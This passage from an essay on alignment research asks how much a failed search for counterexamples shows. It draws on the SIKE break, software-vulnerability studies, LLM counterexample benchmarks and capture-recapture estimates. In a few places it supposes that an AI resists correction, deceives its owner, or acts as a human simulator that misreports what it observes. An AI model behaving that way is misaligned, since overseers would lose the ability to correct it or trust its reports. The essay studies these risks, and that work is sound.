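SIKE is a method for agreeing on a secret key that even a quantum computer was not supposed to be able to recover. It had roughly the most that Christiano hoped for, which was convincing arguments and years of failed attacks. It is based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In 2021 Craig Costello argued for it in "The case for SIKE: a decade of the supersingular isogeny problem" (cited in *The Castryck-Decru Attack on SIDH*, 2022).

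On 5 July 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for new standards. Twenty-five days later Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*, told the competition's discussion forum about a new paper, Castryck and Decru's *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. Their program recovered a SIKE key at the lowest proposed security level in about an hour on a single processor core. Longer keys barely helped, as Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reported times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for the three higher levels.

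Nothing in the earlier record suggested a collapse on this scale. In slides for a talk on the attack, Castryck and Decru (2023) listed the attacks known before it. The best general attack on an ordinary computer took a number of steps that grew as the fourth root of a prime *p*. At the lowest security level *p* has 434 bits, so the attack needed about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far more than anyone could carry out. Two other attacks worked only in special cases, one against versions of SIDH with unbalanced parameters and one against users who kept the same key while an attacker sent them doctored messages. SIKE's designers had chosen parameters and added protections that avoided both.

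The reviewers were competent and had good reasons to look for an attack. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking a reduced version, which Castryck and Decru's program did in about six minutes. The reviewers lacked a particular piece of mathematics. The attack uses a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed, so in principle somebody could have broken the protocol on the day it appeared. One more reviewer who knew that theorem might have helped more than further years of the same kind of work.

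Some of the decade of study also addressed a different problem. SIDH requires the two parties to publish some extra points along with their curves, and the attack depends on those points. It does not solve the general problem of finding a map between two such curves without them. People could cite a long record of failed attempts on that general problem, but SIKE depended on an easier one. Reviewers of an alignment proposal could make the same mistake if they spent years studying a simplified version and the real system gave an attacker, or the AI, something extra to work with.

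Failed attacks are still some evidence of security. Nobody has published an efficient way to break RSA on an ordinary computer, although people have tried since 1977. NIST did not treat a decade of failed attacks on SIKE as sufficient, since it had sent SIKE on for further study rather than making it a standard. But SIKE's reviewers were evidently less likely to find an existing weakness than it seemed, and nobody could have measured that likelihood beforehand.

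### Whether old software runs out of flaws

A program has a finite amount of code, so if people kept repairing its security flaws and made no other changes, the flaws should eventually run out. Whether this happens in practice is disputed. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla examined records for four operating systems and found no convincing decline in the rate of new reports for three of them. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate over long periods.

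In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter answered with a study of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. If flaws didn't run out there, they presumably wouldn't anywhere else. The study covers fifteen versions over seven and a half years, starting with version 2.3, released in May 1998. For each of 140 reported flaws, Ozment and Schechter searched old source code by hand to find the version that introduced it.

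Of these flaws, 87 had been there from the start. People reported 58 of the original flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second, a statistically significant but slow drop. Half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to find.

Ozment and Schechter tried seven models of how the reports slowed down, and one fitted acceptably. According to this model, known as Musa's logarithmic model, the rate fell from 0.051 reports a day to 0.024, or from about one every 20 days to one every 42. They took its output to mean that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws. In its standard form, however, the model doesn't contain a fixed stock of flaws. After *n* reports the rate is

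λ(*n*) = λ₀*e*^(−θ*n*),

where λ₀ is the initial rate and θ sets how fast it falls. This never reaches zero. The first 87 reports roughly halved the rate, so the next 87 would roughly halve it again and take about 2.1 times as long, or some 16 years. On this model the search keeps getting slower but never finishes, so the slowdown seems a safer conclusion than the percentage.

Even the slowdown may have happened because people stopped looking so hard. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people searched, for how long, or how skilled they were. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of people committing security fixes to Mozilla's software rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. That could mean that more people find more flaws, or just that more flaws need more people to fix them. The OpenSSL encryption library shows that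 software with few reported flaws can still contain many. After a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to the library in 2014, the project's activity tripled, and by the end of 2016 developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

Later studies have not settled the question. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and agreed with Ozment and Schechter. Of the 263 flaws they collected, 114 came to light after the earlier study, at a rate of about 8 a year compared with about 19 a year before. The number of known flaws per line of code fell in almost every release, and Firefox improved too. But newly written code was no more reliably secure than before, so developers were still adding flaws while they removed old ones.

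Shi and colleagues acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the method, because a study can't count a flaw that nobody has found yet. Suppose developers add two flaws a year and someone finds each of them five years later, so ten are always hidden. A study with data up to the end of 2020 would correctly count ten at the start of 2016 but only two at the start of 2020, and the software would seem to have improved when it hadn't.

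Studies of Debian, a large collection of free software built around Linux, were less encouraging. *M-STAR* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2018) counted 10,747 vulnerabilities between 2001 and 2016. Both the yearly total and the number per affected package were rising, so the growth of the collection couldn't explain the whole increase. *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues, 2020) found no clear evidence that repairs reduced the rate of new discoveries, even in popular releases that were supposed to be stable.

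*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured how old 5,914 flaws in eleven projects were when developers fixed them. The average age was about four years, and it rose by some 43 days each year. The distribution of ages stretched but kept its shape, which suggests that developers were still adding flaws about as fast as they fixed them. If the average had risen because they were clearing a backlog and adding few new flaws, there should have been relatively few young flaws left. But flawed code was younger on average than code in general, and in some projects the gap was growing. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought that some old parts of these programs might have matured to the point where people no longer found flaws in them.

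These results can be reconciled, because unchanged code can run out of flaws while changes elsewhere in the program add new ones. Ozment and Schechter followed the flaws in one old version, while the Debian studies mostly followed software that people were still extending. AI developers also replace their models often. If each new model needs its own search, developers may learn little about it from a long search on an old one.

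### Better searchers reopen old code

Software testers often find more flaws in code they thought they had finished testing. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe one example, the code that lets Linux communicate with USB devices. Researchers tested it by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. They reported a batch of flaws in 2017 and another in 2019. A different fuzzing tool then found more in versions that others had already fuzzed extensively.

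AI systems have recently done the same on a larger scale. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. Most of the flaws had not yet been repaired, so Anthropic gave few details and outsiders could check only a small part of the claim.

The OpenBSD flaw dates from around the beginning of Ozment and Schechter's study. It went unreported throughout the study and for another twenty years, in a system known for careful review. FFmpeg was one of the eleven projects that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, and the average flaw there had lasted about three years. That average could include only flaws that had been found, and no record of past discoveries can show how many very old flaws remain undiscovered.

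When people stop finding flaws, they may have reached the limit of their own methods. This also fits SIKE, where the searchers had been missing a theorem. The same searchers could truthfully report that they had run out of flaws to find, discover more with a new tool, and run out again, several times over. If human reviewers could not fault an alignment proposal, an AI reviewer, or the AI that the proposal was meant to control, might still easily see a way for it to fail.

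Better searchers could also bring the real end of the flaws closer. If an AI can find flaws faster than developers add them, developers can repair them and fewer will remain. For some software, an alternative to searching is formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. It can make whole kinds of flaw impossible. Alexopoulos and colleagues noted in 2018 that verification takes manual work, and that nobody had formally verified even OpenSSL, because its code includes so many optimizations. A proof's guarantee still depends on the specification and the hardware, as Kocher's timing attack showed for encryption.

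### What alignment lacks

In each of these fields, people can usually tell whether a counterexample is real. Anyone can count the edges of a hollow cube. Castryck and Decru published their program, and Sutherland was ready to demonstrate it to an audience within days, so nobody had to ask whether the attack was plausible. A breaker who describes what a future AI might do can't test the story this way, and building the AI to find out could cause the harm the story describes. Researchers can test parts of some stories on present models, but then they have to argue that the results will apply to later ones.

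Some fields agree on their definitions more than others. Polyhedra and semantic security now have exact definitions, but software flaws are less clearly defined. Ozment and Schechter had to decide whether a group of related reports described one flaw or several, and some of the reports in their databases were suggestions for better design. Such choices affect the counts and may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Alignment reviewers face larger choices of this kind, because they can disagree about whether a story describes a failure at all.

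The consequences of missing a flaw also differ. Developers could tolerate flaws that took 2.6 years to find because they could repair them afterwards, and NIST could drop SIKE before many people relied on it. In Christiano's worst case, the AI resists correction, so the first failure anyone notices may be one that nobody can repair. A slow decline in failures, like OpenBSD's, would be good news for most software, but it wouldn't show whether such an AI's next failure would be the serious one.

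## Experiments on finding counterexamples, and what an unsuccessful search shows

Alignment reviewers can rarely test a failure story, but researchers can measure how well people and language models find counterexamples to simpler things, such as definitions, computer programs and conjectures. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that there is no flaw when the reviewer misses flaws less often.

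### Fifty rounds of attack and repair

The experiment that most resembles the builder and breaker game is about definitions. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) used 20 everyday concepts, ten nouns such as "friend" and "weed" and ten verbs such as "lie" and "forgive". Drucker, a philosopher, wrote a simple definition of each. A language model then described a case that the definition would misclassify, another model revised the definition to handle it, and the process repeated. For example, one definition was that a game is an activity done for fun. The breaker described a professional poker player who is too stressed to enjoy playing. Poker is still a game, so the definition had to be revised.

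In the longest chains, three models from different companies took randomly assigned turns for 50 rounds. A fourth model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged a sample of the counterexamples and definitions.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples the judge accepted as valid | 48% | 9% |
| Average length of a definition | 11 words | 95 words |
| Conciseness, out of 5 | 4.9 | 1.7 |

The definitions may have improved less than the top row alone suggests. Fewer than one attack in ten still worked, but the judge's ratings of the definitions' accuracy rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stopped rising. The later repairs mostly added special cases.

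The breakers kept objecting, but more and more of their objections were invalid. For example, one definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the breaker described a rural family whose nearest neighbours live two miles away. The human raters and the model judge all rejected this because two miles can be close in the country. The instructions required a counterexample in every round, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have stopped if allowed to.

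A low success rate for counterexamples did not mean that a definition was settled, either. In a separate set of ten-round chains in which Opus played both sides, the judge accepted only 23% of the counterexamples to definitions of "expert", one of the lowest rates for any concept. Yet the requirement that an expert understand principles came and went about four times per chain. The builder was undoing its own repairs, and the breaker mostly failed to exploit this.

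Forgetting doesn't seem to explain the breakers' decline. Opus succeeded in 35% of its attacks when it could see every earlier counterexample and repair, and in 36% when it saw only the current definition. More likely, the breakers found the obvious flaws first, and the rest were too hard for these models to find. Even at a success rate of 9%, ten attacks in a row would fail about 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.39), so a builder who stopped after ten failed attacks would often stop too early.

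### Who decides that a counterexample is valid

Those success rates depend on the judge, so Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students checked it by rating 60 counterexamples from the chains in which Opus played both sides. The humans accepted 32% of them on average, while Opus accepted 60%.

The five raters gave 300 verdicts, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those disagreements, Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Opus accepted the counterexample in 84 of the 96 cases where a human accepted it, but also in nearly half of the cases where a human rejected it (96 of 204). The 48% and 9% are therefore probably too high, and Drucker and Mahowald treated the judge's rates as upper bounds.

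The human raters also disagreed with each other. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 57% to 78% of the items, while two people who each accepted 32% at random would agree on about 56%. For example, one definition of "accuse" was to say that someone did something wrong, and the breaker's proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three raters accepted it, one thought it was an accusation that the definition covered, and another found the definition ambiguous. Whether the counterexamples have run out therefore depends partly on whose verdict counts, which is the same discretion over which stories to admit that troubled Shah.

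### From definitions to alignment proposals

The builder in *The Counterexample Game* had to revise the definition after every counterexample, even a bad one, whereas the builder in the ELK game could dispute counterexamples. Some of those 95 words were probably added to fix problems that never existed. Alignment researchers should do better if they can recognize bad failure stories and reject them.

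The concepts may also be part of the problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have no single set of features in common, and if he was right, no repair would ever have produced a perfect definition of "game". By contrast, there is a fact about whether an AI would deceive its owner, even if nobody can find it out in advance. But people can form an opinion in seconds about whether make-believe is a game, and they need far longer to judge a story about how training shapes a neural network. It would be surprising if reviewers agreed more readily about such stories.

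The models were also weaker than those available now, and there were no human players for comparison. Drucker and Mahowald pointed out that philosophers improve their analyses of concepts such as causation, though over decades. The experiment is good evidence that breakers can get worse while the thing they attack stays about as flawed as before, but much weaker evidence about how long a careful group of humans could keep making progress.

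Repair works better when a computer checks the counterexamples, because the model then has real errors to fix. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026), models wrote regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text, and a program gave them examples that their patterns handled wrongly. The success rate reached 90% within four turns, but harder tests exposed failures in patterns that had passed the earlier ones.

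### Searches in which the flaw is known to exist

Researchers can measure how often a breaker misses flaws only if the targets are certain to have them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduces REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs from programming contests. The model has to find an input on which the program gives the wrong answer, and a computer checks the program's output against that of a correct program. Such an input exists for every program in the benchmark, so an unsuccessful search means the model missed a flaw.

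The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found counterexamples for about 9% of the programs. Its contest rating suggested it could solve about 48% of the same problems, so for this model, finding a mistake in someone else's program was harder than writing a correct one. Showing it a correct solution barely helped.

A different way of searching found different flaws. When Sinha and colleagues told o3-mini to generate random inputs and compare each program's answers with those of a slow but simple solution, it again broke about 8% of the programs. Most of these, 6% of all the programs, were ones that its earlier attempts had all failed to break. A team that had repeated the original method would have had no sign that the model could find those flaws.

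These results are from early 2025, although *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) still cites them. Newer models have done much better on a similar task. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models tools for running code and several attempts at each program. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.83% of the programs, but only 23.76% when it answered without reasoning first. The gap between 9% and 65% overstates the progress, because the programs were different and Sinha and colleagues had removed those that random inputs could easily break. Still, a newer model could break a flawed program within a year of an older model failing to.

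Breakers also miss flaws because they test the wrong cases. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment in which the player has to guess a hidden rule. If the rule is "animals" and the player sees three vertebrates, they might guess "vertebrates". Proposing more vertebrates can never correct this mistake, because every vertebrate is an animal, so the answer is always yes. The player has to try something that the guess excludes, such as three insects.

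The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found the rule in 75 of 100 games. About 27% of its tests used examples that fitted its own guess, compared with 66–82% for most models without extended reasoning, which seldom won more than a third of their games. Models that tried harder to refute their own guesses generally won more often. A breaker can make the same mistake with the SmartVault, because testing only thefts that a human can spot will never expose the human simulator.

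In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested models on mathematical questions whose answers were unknown. They gave the models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent papers and asked for a proof, a counterexample or an admission that the question was unresolved. The researchers passed unresolved conjectures, along with the earlier attempts, to a second model and then a third.

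| Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 118 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 75 |

After two searches had found no counterexamples to 92 conjectures, a stronger model proposed counterexamples to six of them. A model reviewer classed most of the earlier counterexamples as standard examples that any specialist would try, but five of these six as requiring a less obvious construction. So the stronger model seems to have found harder counterexamples, rather than just easy ones the others had missed.

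No expert checked these answers, so the true figures may be lower. Many of the counterexamples also relied on loose wording. One refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element and was probably meant to be excluded. Mathematicians can fix the wording and ask again, but if a failure story relied on loose wording in an alignment proposal, the builder would also have to make sure the new wording described what the training would actually do.

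### Lists of hazards and doubts

Some recent work comes closer to what alignment reviewers do, although it lacks a complete list of the right answers. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models analyse the hazards of an AI tool that itself analyses hazards, then checked the results against 29 safety principles. A strong pair recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15. The weaker pair's result looks worse because the tool's instructions encoded the principles. The check looked only for matching phrases, so it may have counted principles that a pair merely mentioned.

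*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) warns that human analysts, too, would plausibly produce different sets of hazards from the same sources, and presents its own list as exploratory. Judging the entries is also difficult. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts showed little agreement about the quality of doubts that a language model had raised about a safety case.

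In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) had AI agents reproduce findings from 20 cancer papers, then look for reasonable changes to the analysis that would overturn the papers' conclusions. The agents flagged 55 of 579 findings. Experts checked ten of the flags and found that nine didn't hold up and the tenth needed further review. As with the definitions, the number of objections was a poor measure of the number of flaws.

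### What an empty search is worth

These miss rates can be turned into a measure of what an unsuccessful search shows. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searches, that a proposal has no plausible failure story. Let *m* be the probability that a search finds nothing even though there is a story. If reviewers never accept a false story, then after an empty search

P(no story) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*).

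Suppose *p* is 20%. If reviewers miss an existing story 30% of the time, an empty search raises the 20% to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 45%. If they miss it only 5% of the time, it rises to about 83%. The table applies the same formula to the program breakers, as if each had searched a program with a 20% chance of being correct.

| Who searched | Chance of missing a flaw | Chance of no flaw after an empty search |
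|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, as tested by Sinha and colleagues | 91% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning, as tested by Shi and colleagues | 76% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning, as tested by Shi and colleagues | 35% | 42% |
| A reviewer who misses 30% | 30% | 45% |
| A reviewer who misses 5% | 5% | 83% |

If o3-mini had searched for a counterexample and found none, that would have been almost no evidence that none existed. Nobody has measured how often people reviewing alignment proposals find a flaw when there is one, so nobody knows how much their unsuccessful searches show.

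More reviewers help if they miss different things. Three independent searches that each miss 30% of the time will all miss with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%, so if all three find nothing, the probability rises from 20% to 90%. But if the three reviewers think so much alike that they always miss the same stories, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at the 45% reached after one search.

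Real reviewers fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that in one case out of ten where a story exists, nobody with the reviewers' training could think of it, and that their other misses are independent. Each reviewer still misses an existing story 30% of the time overall. After three empty searches, the probability that no story exists is now 69%, and adding more reviewers with the same training can't raise it above 71%, because they share the same blind spot.

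Automated breakers can all miss the same flaw too. In *Solvita* (2026), a system for competitive programming, wrong solutions to problems involving deep mathematics often survived three methods of attack. All three relied on a component that couldn't detect the bug.

The way a team organizes its work can also lead its members to miss the same problems. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of review. In one, a human starts from an AI's list of hazards; in the other, everyone works separately and a lead analyst merges the lists at the end. A human who reads the AI's list first may look only where the AI looked. For alignment proposals, separate searches by people from different fields seem a better use of effort than one long discussion, at least at first.

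Even at 90%, there is a one-in-ten chance that a plausible failure story exists. That may be good enough to justify experiments, but it falls far short of the worst-case standard. The starting value of 20% was also made up, and if *p* had started at 2%, three independent searches that found nothing would raise it to only about 43%.

### When a lack of alternatives is evidence

Philosophers of science have studied the same inference. Physicists sometimes defend string theory partly on the grounds that nobody has found a good alternative. In *The No Alternatives Argument* (2015), Richard Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger proved that such a failure can support a theory under certain conditions. Their argument is about rival theories, but it carries over if failure stories take the rivals' place. Let *Y* be the number of plausible failure stories. The conditions then become roughly these:

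1. The reviewers' failure to find a story bears on the proposal's safety only through what it suggests about *Y*.
2. *Y* is independent of how difficult the search is.
3. Reviewers are no more likely to fail when there are more stories, and no less likely to fail when the search is harder.
4. A proposal with more stories is no more likely to be safe.
5. The person judging is unsure about *Y*, and takes seriously at least two values of which the larger makes both failure to find a story and safety less likely.

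If all five hold, then

P(safe | reviewers found nothing) > P(safe).

The theorem doesn't give the size of the increase in probability. In the example above, o3-mini's empty search raises the probability from 20% to 22%, which satisfies the inequality.

The fifth condition explains why the argument can't persuade everybody. Someone who is certain that every proposal has infinitely many plausible stories starts with *p* = 0, and the formula then gives zero after any number of empty searches. This position is consistent, but it assumes the answer to the question. If the other conditions hold, anyone who gives even a small probability to a proposal having no such stories must treat an empty search as evidence that it has none.

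The second condition is more doubtful for alignment. A complicated proposal may have more ways to fail and also be harder to search, so reviewers may find no flaws in the proposals that have the most. Suppose half of all safe proposals fail review because one reviewer raises a mistaken failure story and the others accept it, while 60% of unsafe proposals pass because nobody can follow them. Passing review then lowers the probability that a proposal is safe from 20% to about 17%. The remedy is to insist on proposals simple enough to search, and to check accepted stories as carefully as rejected ones.

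### Stories that nobody has conceived

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, gave a historical reason to distrust such arguments in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have often accepted a theory after eliminating every alternative they could think of, and later scientists have thought of another that fitted the original evidence just as well. Stanford's main examples are nineteenth-century theories of heredity. Charles Darwin supposed that the parts of a parent's body give off particles that form the corresponding parts of the child. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material.

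Stanford's objection to arguments by elimination applies only when nobody has reason to think the list of possibilities is nearly complete. A mechanic who has checked the battery, the fuel and the starter motor may reasonably conclude that the fault is in the ignition, because people know what usually stops a car. Alignment seems much closer to Darwin's situation than to the mechanic's, since the field is young and nobody has built the systems in question.

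Stanford's history is a reason to choose a larger *m* in the formula, but an empty search is still informative unless *m* is 1. Researchers could try to estimate *m* by planting known flaws in proposals and counting how many the reviewers find, as REFUTE does for programs. If reviewers found seven of ten planted flaws, that would be some basis for the 30% used above. But someone has to think of a flaw to plant it, so the test can't measure how often reviewers miss flaws nobody has thought of.

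Dawid has argued that a theory with no known alternatives deserves more trust if earlier theories like that in the same area of physics have usually turned out well. Alignment has no such record, because every ELK strategy so far has a known failure story. The record in cryptography, where SIKE was broken after a decade of review, is at best mixed.

### Estimating what reviewers have missed

Statisticians can use the flaws reviewers have already found to estimate how many remain. One method, *capture-recapture*, comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, an ecologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then later checks how many fish in a second catch are marked.

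Suppose that two people review a proposal separately. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 12, so perhaps she finds half of all flaws. Her 10 would then be half of the total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 4 that neither has seen.

This calculation assumes that the reviewers worked independently, that all the flaws were equally easy to find, and that anyone can tell when two reports describe the same flaw. If both reviewers learned the subject from the same report and tend to notice the same things, they might have 9 flaws in common. The estimated total would then fall to 13.3, and since they found 13 between them, almost none would seem to remain. Convergence like that in the ELK contest can therefore make a search look complete because the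 searchers are similar, even if many flaws remain.

Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If somebody recognized only 3 of the 6 shared flaws, the estimate would be 40 flaws, 21 of them unseen. Tetteh and colleagues first compared hazard analyses by their labels, and found total disagreement when two models had used different names for the same component. Failure stories are especially hard to match, because two stories may differ in every detail and still share a cause. Counting classes of stories would be better, but the reviewers would have to agree on the classes.

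The *Good–Turing* estimate doesn't need a total, so it makes sense even if there are infinitely many stories. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's. It estimates the probability that the next find will be new as the share of finds so far that are of a kind seen only once:

P(next find is new) ≈ *f*₁ / *n*,

where *n* is the number of finds, including repeats, and *f*₁ is the number of different flaws that have turned up exactly once. Suppose critics have sent in 50 valid objections to a proposal. Most repeat each other, but 5 make a point that nobody else made. The chance that the next valid objection is new is then about 5/50, or 10%. This could mean that there is one fairly common objection left, or thousands of rare ones.

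False alarms can distort the estimate badly. Liu and colleagues' agents flagged 55 findings. Suppose 40 of them had one flag each and the other 15 had two. There would be 70 flags in all, and the estimate would give a 40/70, or 57%, chance that the next flag concerns a new finding. But nine of the ten flags that experts checked were false alarms, so the agents might go on raising new objections for a long time without finding many new flaws.

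Both methods also assume that future searchers will be like past ones. If a proposal has 20 flaws that the two reviewers can find and 100 that need mathematics neither of them knows, each reviewer might find about half of the first 20 and none of the other 100. Capture-recapture would then estimate about 20 flaws in total, and the estimate would be the same with a million flaws of the harder kind. Good–Turing fails for the same reason, because flaws that these reviewers can't see never appear in *f*₁ or *n*.

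A stronger breaker, or one who thinks differently, can find different kinds of failure. Part of Shi and colleagues' system attacks programs that compress data with a technique called hashing. About 0.4% of the programs were vulnerable to this attack, and removing it lowered the overall success rate from 51.4% to 51.0%, a drop that could be mistaken for noise. Yet the attack broke every program it applied to, and the results without it contained no evidence that this kind of attack existed.
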